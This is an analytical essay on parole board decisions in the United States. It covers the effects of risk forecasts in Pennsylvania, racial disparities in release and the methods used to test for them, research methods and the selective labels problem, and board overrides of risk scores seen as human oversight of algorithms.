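Board members paroled people with better forecasts more often, even when the members had not seen the forecasts. The case files already contained much of the information behind the forecasts, such as misconduct and criminal record. High agreement between a board and a tool therefore doesn't show that the tool influenced anyone.

The main exception in the table is people with a nonviolent offense and a forecast of violence, whose grant rate was 15 points lower when members saw the forecast. One would expect a forecast to matter most for this group, because their current crime doesn't suggest they will be violent. Violent offenders with a medium-reliability forecast of violence had a similar drop, from 61 to 43 percent. Berk doesn't report how many people were in these groups, so the drops may be partly chance.

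### The same number of people, but a different mix

The overall rate could hide changes in who got parole. To look for these changes, Berk trained a model to imitate the decisions members had made with forecasts, then used it to predict what they would have decided with forecasts in cases where they had none. The model predicted refusal for 17 percent of the people the board had paroled and parole for 48 percent of those it had refused.

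This is weak evidence that the forecasts changed anything. The model reproduces only about 70 percent of members' decisions, so its predictions would differ from the real decisions in about 30 percent of cases even if forecasts had no effect. The 17 and 48 percent together come to about 29 percent of all cases.

For a better comparison, Berk and Fink trained a second model on decisions made without forecasts and compared its predictions with the first model's for the same people. The predictions differed in about 13 percent of first-hearing cases. The effect of showing forecasts may be smaller, because two models trained on different cases will disagree somewhat anyway, and Berk and Fink don't report how much.

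They found that 18 percent of predicted refusals became paroles and 11 percent of predicted paroles became refusals, and concluded that changes toward parole were more likely. That is true of the shares, but the models predicted parole for most people, so more applicants would have lost parole (about 8 in every 100) than gained it (about 5). This fits the slightly lower grant rate and gives little support to Berk's suggestion that forecasts could reduce "over-incarceration."

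If a forecast changes which people the board releases but not how many, the prison population hardly changes. Fewer of the people released commit new crimes if the board replaces higher-risk people with lower-risk ones. Laqueur and Copus calculated this as their first alternative for New York, though in Pennsylvania the board changed far fewer decisions. Berk and Fink suggest that members may have a habitual sense of what fraction to release. If so, a forecast helps them choose among applicants without making them more willing to grant parole, and a legislature that wants a smaller prison population would also have to change the standard for release.

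### Arrests after release

To see whether arrests fell, Berk used a regression discontinuity design. This means plotting parolees' arrest rates by hearing date and checking whether the trend line jumps on the date the forecasts arrived. Arrest rates may drift for many reasons, but a gradual drift wouldn't cause a sudden jump. The analysis covers 10,381 people paroled at their first hearing between 2011 and 2013, each followed for two years.

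At the cut-off, the odds of a nonviolent arrest, compared with no arrest, fell by 19 percent, and the odds of a violent arrest fell by 34 percent. Based on Berk's figures for the odds just before the change, about 30 of every 100 parolees were arrested instead of 35, and about 2.3 instead of 3.3 were arrested for a violent crime.

Berk compares the decline in arrests with what the board could have achieved by relying on the forecasts alone. In Berk's account, 58 percent of people released at their first hearing were arrested within two years, and releasing only those with a no-arrest forecast would have cut this to 27 percent, a reduction of just over half. Berk concludes that the actual decline was roughly half of this projected reduction. But arrests fell by only about a seventh, which is closer to a quarter of the projected reduction. The evaluation's own data also show an arrest rate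 of about 33 percent, and Berk doesn't explain why it differs from the 58 percent figure.

The decline also seems too large to have come from the changes in decisions. In Berk's first comparison, 37 percent of the people whom the model switched from refusal to parole had a no-arrest forecast, compared with 30 percent of those it switched from parole to refusal. Even if the board had replaced 17 of every 100 parolees in this way and every forecast had come true, arrests would have fallen by only about one per 100 parolees, not five. Berk acknowledges this but points out that the decision data come from the start-up period, while the arrest data run longer. Members may also have learned to use the older information better, since the project included a lot of training about risk.

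Another change at the same time could have lowered arrests. Berk's working paper says nobody knew of one, but the journal version notes that a reviewer had pointed to the state's Justice Reinvestment Initiative, a corrections reform program.

One weakness of the method here is that the forecasts arrived over about six months, so there was no single date when a jump should appear. Berk tried four cut-off dates and got similar results. But the cut-off and the hearing date were so closely related that it was hard to separate a jump from a trend. Berk and Fink say that small changes to the trend line could substantially change the size of the effect.

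Their results for other prisoners are also less clear. When they analyzed groups separately, only people at their first hearing showed a convincing fall in arrests. Among people who had already failed on parole, the estimated odds of a violent arrest rose by 66 percent, although this could be due to chance. Across all 27,646 parolees, the estimated odds of a violent arrest fell by 34 percent during supervision, but by only 19 percent when they also counted arrests after supervision ended.

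Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because some people are arrested for things they didn't do and some offenders are never caught. If police or parole officers changed how closely they watched parolees in 2013, arrests could have fallen without any change in parolees' behavior.

### The guideline and the luck of the draw

Pennsylvania's members also had a release guideline during this period. *Parole Supervision on the Margins* (LaForest-Tucker, 2024), a draft study of the same board, uses records from 2005 to 2019. At first hearings, the guideline suggested release for about 80 percent of applicants. The board paroled about 70 percent of those people and 60 percent of all applicants. Of every 100 applicants, the board refused about 24 against the guideline and released about 4 against it, a ratio of about six to one, as in Colorado in fiscal 2023. The study doesn't report these figures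 separately for the years before and after the forecasts were introduced, so it's unclear from them whether the forecasts changed how often members overrode the guideline.

The choice of interviewers clearly affected whether a prisoner was paroled. A board member and a hearing examiner usually interviewed the prisoner together and voted separately, and another member broke ties. The scheduler assigned them to prisons and dates without knowing which prisoners they would see. LaForest-Tucker found that lenient board members were 10 percentage points more likely to parole someone than strict ones, and lenient hearing examiners 12 points more likely. Both gaps are much larger than the 4-point difference in grant rates between people with and without a forecast.

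## Race and parole release when risk is taken into account

In Pennsylvania, a prisoner's chance of parole depended partly on which interviewers were scheduled. Elsewhere, boards' own figures show that release also varies with race. According to the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law, New York's board has granted release to 42.11 percent of white applicants and 33.38 percent of applicants of color since 2016. The center calls this a 23.14 percent disparity, apparently dividing the 8.7-point gap by the average of the two rates. It reports a wider disparity, 32.38 percent, for 2022 to 2025.

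If the board had paroled people of color at the same rate as white people, 3,787 more people of color would have been released since 2016, according to New York Amsterdam News' *Parole release racial gap widens under Hochul, says NYU report* (2025). The board replied that its members consider each person individually.

Alabama's parole board granted parole to 12 of 61 Black applicants (20 percent) and 17 of 64 white applicants (27 percent) in June 2026, according to the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles. One month is a small sample, and four more grants to Black applicants would have closed the gap. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about a third of months.

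Figures like these are rare. Wang names only New York and Massachusetts as states that publish grant rates by race, although Alabama's monthly reports include them too. Raw rates can't show whether a board treats similar people differently, because the groups may differ in their crimes, records and risk. Researchers have tried two ways to address this problem.

### Comparing equally risky applicants

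The more obvious approach, called the release-rate test, compares how often a board releases equally risky people of different races. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants all have low risk scores, and the board paroles 70 of the white applicants and 55 of the Black ones. The score can't explain the difference. Researchers usually carry out this test with regression.

Huebner and Bynum (2008), in *The Role of Race and Ethnicity in Parole Decisions*, modeled how long young people imprisoned for serious crimes in one state waited for parole. Black prisoners waited longer than white prisoners even after the researchers accounted for the parole guideline score, the offense, conduct in prison, and the person's community.

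*Caged Birds and Those That Hear Their Songs* (Garavito, Hritz and Blume, 2024) examined a decade of parole decisions in South Carolina and found that race and sex predicted release. A 2016 New York Times analysis found that New York's board released fewer than one in six Black or Hispanic men at their first hearing, compared with one in four white men. The NYU Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law says the gap remained after the newspaper controlled for earlier offenses and the seriousness of the crime.

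Kristen Bell's *A Stone of Hope* (2019) looks at Californians sentenced as juveniles. The University of Oregon's *Study finds parole ‘a roll of the dice’* reports that race, having a private lawyer and opposition from the victim's family each significantly affected the odds of parole among candidates who had taken part in programs and had no recent misconduct. Panels had the most room to decide either way on these stronger candidates.

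Several older studies found no gap, and Anwar and Fang (2012) review some of them in *Testing for Racial Prejudice in the Parole Board Release Process*. Leo Carroll and Margaret Mondrick studied 243 prisoners who went before a board in 1970 and 1971 and found that race had no effect on the decision. Morgan and Smith found no effect among 762 Alabama prisoners, and Huebner and Bynum found none in an earlier study of men imprisoned for sexual offenses. Joan Petersilia, however, found that minority prisoners served a larger share of their sentences than white prisoners in Texas but a smaller share in Michigan.

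Even if Carroll and Mondrick's 243 prisoners had been split evenly by race, a study of that size would be more likely to miss a ten-point racial gap than to detect it. The mixed results may also reflect real differences between boards in different states and decades.

The estimated racial gap can also depend on what researchers hold constant. Anwar and Fang used records of 14,309 men released from Pennsylvania prisons from 1996 on. Among men with the same minimum and maximum sentences and similar ages and types of crime, Black men served about 0.6 months less than white men, and Hispanic men served three months less. But for similar crimes, judges had given Black men minimum sentences 0.8 months longer than those of white men, and Hispanic men minimum sentences two months longer. When Anwar and Fang stopped holding the sentence constant, time served hardly differed by race. The same board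 decisions therefore look lenient toward minority prisoners in the first comparison and neutral in the second.

### Comparing what people do after release

The other approach, the outcome test, compares reoffending among the people a board released, without examining their applications. The economist Gary Becker proposed it for bank lending. If a bank demands more of minority borrowers, the ones it accepts should default less than its white borrowers. Likewise, if a parole board sets a stricter standard for Black prisoners, those it releases should reoffend less than the white prisoners it releases.

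The test is useful because a researcher doesn't need to know everything the board knew. However, it compares averages, while a board's release standard concerns the riskiest person it is willing to release. Two invented groups of 100 applicants, in which every person's true risk is known, can illustrate this problem.

| True risk of reoffending | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 people | 20 people |
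| 20% | 20 people | 40 people |
| 30% | 20 people | 40 people |
| **Fair board, releases everyone: reoffenders** | **16 of 100 (16%)** | **22 of 100 (22%)** |
| **Biased board, refuses Group B at 30% risk: reoffenders** | **16 of 100 (16%)** | **10 of 60 (17%)** |

The fair board applies one standard to everyone, but the people it releases from Group B reoffend more, so the outcome test suggests that it favored Group B. The biased board refuses 40 people in Group B who are as risky as 20 people it releases from Group A, yet it passes the test almost perfectly. The test is wrong about both boards because Group B has fewer low-risk people to pull down the average risk of those released. Economists call this the inframarginality problem.

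Parole offers a possible solution because a board decides when to release someone as well as whether to. If it holds each prisoner until his risk falls to the highest level it will accept, the average risk of the people released equals that level, and comparing averages across racial groups is fair. Two studies rely on this reasoning but reach different conclusions.

Mechoulan and Sahuguet (2011), in *Assessing Racial Discrimination in Parole Release*, used national records of people who finished parole between 1983 and 2003. They dropped states with unreliable data, which left a preferred sample of 102,765 men. Among men released by a board, 43 percent of Black parolees and 32 percent of white parolees violated parole. Utah was the only state where the gap was smaller than ten percentage points. Black and white prisoners with the same sentence had spent about the same time in prison.

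Taken literally, the test result implies that boards were stricter with white prisoners. Mechoulan and Sahuguet don't claim this was deliberate. They suggest that boards may try to give both races equal time in prison, even if this leads to unequal violation rates. The published version, *Assessing Racial Disparities in Parole Release* (2015), concludes that the violation rates don't fit a bias against Black prisoners.

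Parole officers and boards decide whether a violation such as a missed appointment sends someone back to prison. *Revolving Doors*, a study of Texas records, found that race and ethnicity influenced decisions to revoke parole. If officers are stricter with Black parolees, Black parolees will have a higher violation rate even if the board judged everyone's risk correctly.

Mechoulan and Sahuguet reply that the same officers also supervise people whom the law released automatically, and that the racial gap is smaller in that group. In Wisconsin after 1999, the gap was almost 22 points among people released by the board and 12 points among those released automatically. This check is reasonable but not decisive, because the two Wisconsin groups entered prison at different times and the records follow them for different periods.

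Anwar and Fang avoid part of the problem by counting only returns to prison for a new violent or sexual crime, where officers have little choice. They also look only at the roughly 6,200 men released after their minimum sentence but before their maximum, because the timing argument doesn't apply to the others. A man released at his minimum may have been far safer than the board required, and one released at his maximum may have been more dangerous than it would have accepted.

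Anwar and Fang (2012) found no significant difference in violent reoffending by race, and therefore no evidence of prejudice. The journal version, Anwar and Fang (2015), covers releases between 1999 and 2003 and reaches the same conclusion. When the 2012 paper counted any return to prison instead, Black parolees had the higher rate, which would have suggested bias against white prisoners. Anwar and Fang prefer the violent-crime measure because only that measure fits their model of how a board behaves. For example, the model predicts that men held to their maximum sentence will be the most likely to reoffend, and those men did have the highest rate of violent reoffending.

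But violent crimes were rare. Only about 120 men, or 1.3 percent of those released before their maximum sentence, committed one on parole. The estimated monthly rate was about 50 percent higher for Black parolees than for white ones, but the margin of error runs from roughly 40 percent lower to more than twice as high, so the estimate doesn't rule out moderate prejudice in either direction.

The outcome test also misses some kinds of unequal treatment. A board might believe that Black prisoners are riskier on average and hold them longer than white prisoners with identical files. If the belief is accurate, both groups will reoffend at the same rate after release, and the board will pass the test even though it held individuals longer because of their race. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and a release-rate test could detect it.

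Both studies also assume, as Laqueur and Copus did for New York, that boards care only about what people do after release. If a board weighs punishment too, reoffending among the people it releases is weaker evidence of the standard it applied to each race.

### Georgia's board and its Black members

If parole board members of different races judge prisoners differently, changing a board's racial makeup should change its decisions. Godfrey, Tan and Zapryanova tested this in *The Effect of Parole Board Racial Composition on Prisoner Outcomes* (2024), using records of 134,388 men, about 60 percent of them Black, who entered Georgia prisons after 1980 and left before 2008.

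Georgia's five parole board members never meet to discuss a case or interview the prisoner. A staff rater scores the man's criminal history and the severity of his crime, and the guideline turns the scores into a recommended release month. The file then goes to members in random order until three have voted the same way. Individual votes are state secrets, so Godfrey and colleagues matched each man with the board that was serving when the rater scored his file. They compared periods with different shares of Black members, accounting for sentence, earlier convictions, guideline scores and the trend over time. That share ranged from zero at one point in the late 1980s to 60 percent in the early 2000s.

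Georgia's board chose the recommended month in 57 percent of cases, a later one in 32 percent and an earlier one in 10 percent. When it departed from its guideline, it usually chose more time in prison, as Colorado's board did in fiscal 2023.

Godfrey and colleagues report that when the Black share of the board rises by ten percentage points, or half a seat, the board becomes 5.6 points less likely to set a later release month for Black prisoners, relative to white prisoners, and 5.2 points more likely to set an earlier one. Black prisoners also serve 54 fewer days, and their rate of return to prison within three years falls by almost 16 points.

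These effects are too large to be right. Of all the men, 33 percent returned to prison within three years, but on this reading a rise in the Black share from zero to 60 percent would have cut Black men's return rate by nearly 80 percentage points.

The extra effects for Black prisoners are almost certainly a tenth of the size stated in the paper. One set of its models estimates a single effect for all prisoners, and another estimates separate effects by race. The single effect should be close to the average of the two groups' effects. It is close for every decision and outcome in the main tables if the extra effect describes a change from no Black members to an entirely Black board, but not if it describes a ten-point increase in the board's Black share. The next table shows the results recalculated on that basis for one additional Black member, using the specification that Godfrey and colleagues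 prefer.

| Change with one more Black member of five | White prisoners | Black prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Board agreed with the guideline | +6.9 points | +7.0 points |
| Board set a later month | −4.9 points | −6.0 points |
| Board set an earlier month | −2.0 points | −1.0 point |
| Time served | +38 days | +27 days |
| Returned to prison within three years | +5.4 points | +2.3 points |

With more Black members, the board followed its guideline more often for both races. Black prisoners gained about 11 days and three points of reoffending relative to white prisoners, but they didn't serve less time than before. The increases in both columns may partly reflect other changes over those 28 years. When Godfrey and colleagues compared only files that the same rater had scored in the same year, the increase for white prisoners shrank to about 14 days and was not statistically significant, but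 a small relative gain for Black prisoners remained.

They also compared boards with and without any Black member. Under the all-white board, Black parolees returned to prison for violations more often than white parolees with the same guideline score. Once the board had a Black member, that gap closed, and for nearly every outcome a Black majority made no further difference. This is weak evidence about the first Black member's effect, because the board was all white for only one period and anything else that changed in Georgia around then could explain the difference.

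Black parolees released by all-white boards violated parole more often than white parolees. If the boards had simply been prejudiced and set a higher bar for releasing Black prisoners, those parolees should have violated less often. Godfrey and colleagues think that boards with Black members chose better parole conditions. These boards required alcohol counseling more often, and drug assessments less often, for Black parolees relative to white ones. Other research links alcohol support groups to less reoffending.

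In New York, by contrast, the racial gap in release rates grew as the parole board became more diverse. In 2016 the board had one Black man and no Latinos among its 13 members. It later had six Black and three Hispanic members out of 16, according to Black Agenda Report. The release rates are raw, so a change in the applicants could explain the growth. In Georgia, it was also the first Black member who seemed to matter, and New York already had one.

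### When the score carries the disparity

A release-rate test treats the risk score as a fair measure of risk. Wang objects that scores rely on criminal justice data that reflect years of racial bias. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same behavior, a Black applicant will have a higher score than a white applicant who is equally likely to reoffend.

Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants have behaved identically, but the Black applicants have been arrested more often. As a result, 50 Black and 30 white applicants are scored as medium risk, and the rest as low risk. The board paroles 60 percent of low-risk people and 30 percent of medium-risk people, whatever their race, so it releases 51 white and 45 Black applicants. A researcher who controls for the score will find no racial gap, because the whole gap comes from the score.

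The same problem can affect assessments that people write. WitnessLA, a news site, describes a study of California parole in which commissioners weighed racially disparate psychological assessments. The researchers recommended relying less on some past evaluations. State officials have been trying to make the evaluations more uniform.

In principle, the outcome test could reveal a biased score. If the score overstated Black applicants' risk, Black parolees should reoffend less than white parolees with the same score. But the outcomes are later arrests, made by the same police whose earlier arrests may have inflated the score, and violations reported by parole officers. Bias that affects both the score and the outcomes can make a faulty score look accurate.

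Defenders of scores can reply that a score at least limits members' discretion. Without one, members would still see the arrest record, along with the applicant's face, manner and name, and each member could weigh these differently. A score gives the same points to everyone with the same record, and analysts can examine its items and remove any that do harm. Huebner and Bynum's result supports this reply, since the racial difference they found remained after they accounted for the guideline score. Members' discretion, or something else the score didn't cover, had added to any disparity in the score.

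But a score or guideline limits only the members who follow it, and members in New York and Colorado often don't. A fair score would not guarantee fair releases there, so researchers need to know whether members override it equally often for each race. Alabama's monthly reports don't show this, because they list grants by race separately from agreement with the guideline. Heller and colleagues asked New York to publish its decisions by commissioner and by the applicant's race. If those records also included the risk score, anyone could run both tests.

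## What the research methods can and cannot show

If boards published scores, votes and race together, researchers could run both tests for bias. They still wouldn't know why a member refused someone, or what that person would have done if released. Every method of studying parole boards leaves at least one of these questions unanswered.

### Override counts

An official override count, such as Colorado's, is the best evidence of how often a board departs from its guideline and in which direction. It covers nearly all decisions in a period and doesn't rely on anyone's memory. But the result depends on definitions, as Alabama's "conformance rate" did, and a count can't show whether the board member or the guideline was right.

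As with Pennsylvania's forecasts, agreement with the guideline also does not show that it influenced anyone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail. The judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random. The decision matched the recommendation in about 76 percent of those cases and in 70 percent of the cases where the judge never saw it, so most of the agreement would probably have occurred without the recommendation.

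### Regressions on case files

A regression on case files estimates how much more often a board refuses parole to people with a given characteristic than to people whose files are otherwise similar. It can reveal patterns that members don't notice or wouldn't admit, such as New York's similar treatment of murderers and burglars.

Comparing cases that match on paper is a limited method because files omit much of what members saw and heard. Suppose two men have the same crime, risk score and prison record. At his interview, one says he plans to visit his former wife, who moved away to escape him. The panel refuses him and paroles the other man. If the data omit the remark, the two cases look identical and the difference looks arbitrary. If most men who make such remarks are serving time for domestic violence, the effect of the remarks will appear in a regression as an effect of the offense.

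Researchers can add some of the missing variables. *Parole Board Decision-Making using Adversarial Risk Analysis*, a 2024 article, describes a study of 300 high-risk violent men in New Zealand. Once the researchers controlled for risk based on unchangeable facts, the quality of the release plan was the most directly relevant factor in release. Few of the data sets behind the American studies include a measure of that quality. In a regression without one, the effect of a good plan could appear as the effect of something that tends to accompany it, such as having a family.

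### Written reasons and transcripts

Members usually write their reasons after deciding, for others such as a court. Their reasons can therefore change when the audience does, as California governors' reasons did after the courts accepted lack of insight as a ground for refusing parole.

Time pressure also encourages members to reuse phrases. Serin and Wardrop (2017), in *Myths & Facts*, repeat a press report of a board member who made 100 decisions a day from files. In an eight-hour day, that allows less than five minutes for each, including writing the reasons. Such a member who feels uneasy about a prisoner may just pick "risk concerns" from the usual list.

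Boards write their reasons after the decision, so coding those reasons shows which grounds a board thinks it can defend, not which one decided the case. Transcripts are better evidence because members ask their questions before deciding, but they leave out tone of voice and anything members say to each other in private.

Parole board members' reasons are more credible when they give them at the time and not to a court, as Pennsylvania's members did in questionnaires. *Causal Attributions in Expert Parole Decisions* (Carroll, 1978) used 272 of these questionnaires and found that members recommended parole more readily when they thought the cause of the crime was temporary rather than lasting. However, members gave even these answers after making their decision.

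### Observation, interviews and surveys

An observer can record what the files leave out, such as how many minutes a case takes and what members ask about. The samples are usually small, and members may behave differently when someone is watching. Observation also works only where the decision is made in the room. In Pennsylvania, Carroll and colleagues found that the interviewer in effect decided, so watching the interviewer was nearly the same as watching the board. In Georgia, members vote separately on a file, so there is no meeting to observe.

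Interviews show what members believe they are doing and what they mean by words like "insight," but they are poor evidence of how much weight members give each factor. Serin began work with Canada's parole board by surveying its members, but warns in *Summary of the Structured Parole Decision Making Framework (SPDMF)* (2018) that self-reports are not a very reliable guide to what people do. The English members who greatly overestimated their board's release rate are an example.

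Survey answers also depend on the question. In a 2008 survey that Serin and Wardrop cite, 40 percent of jurisdictions called victims' input "very influential," while the board members Polowek surveyed ranked it 14th of 18 factors. In *Parole Decision-Making and Empirical Practice*, Rieger and Serin (2024) surveyed 62 members in the United States and Canada, and most said they used validated risk tools and weighed factors that research supports. Members' training taught them that this is the right answer, though many may do what they reported.

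Researchers can compare case data with board members' own accounts to see whether members decide cases the way they say they do. A Portland State University study of Oregon's board, for example, combined data from 763 life-with-parole cases with surveys, interviews and data on reoffending.

### Invented cases

Real prisoners differ in many ways at once, but with invented cases a researcher can change one fact, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes. In Carroll's 1980 experiment, only the analyst's label of "good risk" or "poor risk" varied, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the label.

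To study how parole board members search for information, Renée Gobeil and Ralph Serin gave invented cases online to nine members of the New Zealand Parole Board in 2009. Members could look up extra details before deciding. They reached different decisions and looked up different amounts of information. They opened details that bear on reoffending more often than less relevant ones, such as mental health status. Commissioners' real decisions may differ because their caseloads differ, but giving members the same invented cases rules out that explanation.

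The study had only nine participants, so one member's change of mind moves a result by 11 percentage points. No victim was in the room and no newspaper would report a mistake, so members may have been bolder or more careful than usual. The details they opened show what they wanted to know, which isn't necessarily what changed their decisions.

*Parole Board Decision-Making using Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2024) used a realistic case report to ask two New Zealand board members how likely various outcomes were and how good or bad each would be. Asking both questions separates a member's forecast from how much the member minds a bad release, which decision records can't do. With only two members, the study can demonstrate the technique but can't show how a whole board decides.

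Some researchers have other people stand in for board members, who are few and busy. Cunius and Miller asked 467 online participants to act as board members and rate fictional prisoners who differed in gender identity and crime (sexual assault or theft). A sample that large can detect small effects, but only among members of the public, who have no parole training or caseload and will not be blamed for their decisions.

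### Who gets access

Boards decide who may watch hearings, interview members or see files, which affects what researchers can find. After Kristen Bell published her study of Californians sentenced as juveniles, the board's executive officer, Jennifer Shaffer, said she disagreed with its conclusions. A lawsuit by Bell and three other researchers alleges that Shaffer would release the records they had asked for only if Bell left the project, Courthouse News reports.

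The researchers wanted data on race so that software could look for patterns in more than 50,000 hearing transcripts. A state judge eventually ordered the prison department to hand the data over, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that represented the researchers.

Boards have good reasons to protect files that contain victims' addresses and medical records. But if they admit mainly researchers they trust, the published studies will over-represent boards that are comfortable with scrutiny. Other sources have the opposite bias. The Vera researchers got their transcripts from a group that helps prisoners, and almost all were from hearings where parole was refused.

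### The selective labels problem

Researchers can see whether people reoffend only if the board releases them. Nobody knows what the others would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem, and it limits any claim that a board denied parole to people who would not have reoffended.

Two hypothetical parole boards review identical groups of 200 applicants, and each releases 100 people. Board A releases everyone with a low risk score. Board B also considers two facts that the score leaves out, recent threats and the quality of the release plan.

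| Group | People | Would reoffend if released | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score, no threats | 80 | 8 | Releases | Releases |
| Low score, recent threats | 20 | 10 | Releases | Refuses |
| High score, sound release plan | 20 | 5 | Refuses | Releases |
| High score, everyone else | 80 | 40 | Refuses | Refuses |
| **Reoffenders among the 100 released** | | | **18** | **13** |

An analyst has Board B's records but no data on threats. The board refused parole to 20 people with low risk scores, and 10 percent of the low-scoring people it released reoffended. The analyst assumes that the 20 would have reoffended at the same rate and concludes that the board wrongly refused 18 of them. In fact, 10 of the 20 would have reoffended.

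Suppose that Board B had refused those 20 because their crimes were notorious, and that only one of them would have reoffended. The board's record would still be 13 reoffenders among 100 people released. So an analyst can't tell from the reoffending rate whether those refusals were well judged or mostly mistaken.

The problem affects the two kinds of override unequally. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from a lender. The company could see whether borrowers repaid when loan officers approved applications that an algorithm would have rejected, but not when officers rejected applications that it would have approved, because no loan was made.

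In Colorado, analysts could follow the 151 people whom single members released against the guideline in fiscal 2023. The 934 they refused against it are the harder cases, and they make up 26 percent of the 3,553 decisions. If all 934 would have reoffended, the members were right every time, and if none would have, the guideline was. By D'Amour's reasoning, these cases alone could make the members' error rate anything from 26 points lower than the guideline's to 26 points higher. (Many of the 934 soon reached a mandatory release date, so following them would narrow the range.)

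Researchers can close such a gap only with assumptions or extra data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates under two conditions. Among people with the same recorded facts, the board's choice must be unrelated to their risk, and every kind of person must have had some chance of release. If members use information missing from the data, the method gives only a range, and only for some ways of counting errors. Parole decisions probably fail both conditions, since members hear unrecorded information and some notorious prisoners have almost no chance of release.

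To get more data, Laqueur and Copus followed men whom New York's board had refused and who left prison when their sentences ended. Half of these men got out within about nine months of their last hearing, so they had little time to become safer. The researchers also made one comparison using only men whose later records were known, which avoided guesses about unobserved outcomes. Police arrested 21 of the 4,168 paroled men for murder. If the board had instead chosen the same number of men from this group with the lowest predicted risk of violence, there would have been 14 arrests for murder. This is modest evidence, because a difference of seven arrests could be partly luck.

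Choosing cases by their outcome can make a decision method look better than it is. Serin describes tests of a framework that starts from a risk estimate and has board members rate seven further areas, such as release plans. Coders applied it to old files without knowing the board's decision or what happened later, which is a good safeguard against hindsight. The framework improved accuracy by 4 to 6 percent overall and by 40 percent in 42 notorious cases of violent failure on parole. The 40 percent figure is weak evidence for the framework because all 42 people had failed, so any rule that refused parole to more of them would also have improved accuracy.

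### What better evidence would need

A board could first finalize the risk score before the member forms a view of the case. Colorado can't fully do this while members supply some of the guideline's items. If members also recorded their own estimate of risk before seeing the score, analysts could tell whether they refused parole because they disagreed with the forecast or for another reason.

Randomly assigning cases to members would help with selective labels because each member's applicants would be similar on average. If Boards A and B had similar applicants, for example, the 18 reoffenders among Board A's 100 low-scoring parolees and the 8 among Board B's 80 would imply that 10 of the 20 applicants Board B denied were likely to reoffend. Laqueur and Copus couldn't use this method because their data didn't identify the commissioners. Even with random assignment, if the most lenient member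 paroled 40 percent of applicants, researchers would have no direct evidence about the other 60 percent.

A board could also show the score in a random half of cases, as in Dane County. Here are invented results for such a trial.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 400 | 400 |
| Released and reoffended | 120 | 80 |

Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would reoffend. Members who saw the score released 40 fewer of these people, so they must have refused about 40 more. Members refused 600 people in each group, so those who saw the score must also have refused about 40 fewer people who would not reoffend. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing how many of the refused people would have reoffended.

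In the Wisconsin trial, the judge made about as many errors with the tool's recommendation as without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the tool alone would have done worse, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. Parole may differ, because the judge mostly departed from the tool to be more lenient, while parole boards often do so to refuse release.

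Agreement with the score is also a poor measure of whether it helped. In a field experiment reported in *Better Together?* (2025), child protection workers who could see a risk score achieved better outcomes for children, although they didn't focus their investigations on the children with the highest scores. They apparently made better use of other information. Researchers who counted only overrides would have concluded that the tool had failed.

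If a board won't hide scores from members, it can introduce them in stages. Pennsylvania did this, but staff handled violent cases first, so the groups being compared were different. Choosing by lottery which prisons get the tool first would avoid this problem, and comparing prisons in the same month would remove the effect of any statewide change. Serin reports that in Connecticut, revocations for new offenses fell by 16 percentage points, or 72 percent, after the board adopted the framework. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of that drop the framework caused.

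Even a perfect trial that judged parole decisions by reoffending would count a refusal as an error when the board meant it as punishment. Laqueur and Copus call this problem omitted payoff bias. Researchers could separate such refusals from bad forecasts only if members recorded in each case whether they refused because of the risk or the crime, before anyone asked them to defend the decision.

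## Overrides of risk scores as human oversight of algorithms

Many rules on artificial intelligence require "human oversight," meaning that a person checks an algorithm's output and can reject it. Parole boards have worked this way for decades. Their risk scores come from simple formulas, but members do much the same job as someone overseeing a more complex system. They see a forecast, know some things it leaves out, and decide whether to follow it.

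### How often boards depart from their tools

A dash in the table means that there is no figure, often because the tool makes no suggestion that a board could override.

| Board | Tool and what it measures | Suggested releases refused | Suggested refusals overridden | Period | Written reasons required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, single members | Guideline: risk and readiness | 47.5% | 9.5% | Fiscal 2023 | For any departure |
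| Colorado, single members | Same guideline | 21.7% | 31.7% | Fiscal 2020 | For any departure |
| Pennsylvania, first hearings | Guideline: risk, programs and conduct | About 30% | About 20% | 2005–2019 | For refusals |
| Alabama, 2020 sheet | Score sheet: risk, severity and four other factors | At least 71% | — | Fiscal 2025 | For decisions |
| Alabama, 2025 sheet | Same six factors, stricter scoring | About 31% | — | June 2026 | For decisions |
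| New York | COMPAS: risk only | — | — | — | For refusing someone with low scores |
| California | Psychologist's rating of risk | — | — | — | For refusals |
| Washington, crimes before 18 | Expert's estimate of risk | — | — | — | For refusals |
| England and Wales | OASys scores and psychologists' reports on risk | — | — | — | For refusals |

Colorado's board is the only one here that publishes both override rates. The Pennsylvania rates come from LaForest-Tucker's rounded figures. They differ much less than the override counts, which have a ratio of six to one, because the guideline suggested release for four in five applicants.

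### Why overrides often lean toward refusal

One explanation is that members get blamed when someone they release commits a murder, but not when they refuse someone who would not have reoffended, because nobody finds out about that mistake. Gaes and Laskorunsky add that members are political appointees, so criticism of their decisions also falls on the governor. They conclude that the safest course for a member is to release as few people as possible.

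The other explanation is that members have aims that the score doesn't measure. Most of these aims favor refusal, though in principle they could favor either outcome. A terrible crime, an angry victim or a poor show of remorse can count against a low-risk prisoner, while few considerations besides illness, old age and long time served count in favor of a high-risk one.

Colorado's reversal in fiscal 2020 is a good test of both, because the guideline stayed the same while the overrides changed direction. A 2019 law had made it harder to refuse parole to some low-risk people, but it can't explain why board members released more high-risk people. Ford counted 747 releases against the guideline that year. Of these, 477 were not borderline cases, because the person had high or very high risk and only low or medium readiness.

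The pandemic explains only part of the change. Ford found that the board linked 508 of its 5,077 releases that year to COVID-19. Even if the board would have refused all 508 people without the pandemic, its grant rate would have been 53 percent instead of 58.5 percent. In fiscal 2023, the rate calculated the same way was 39 percent.

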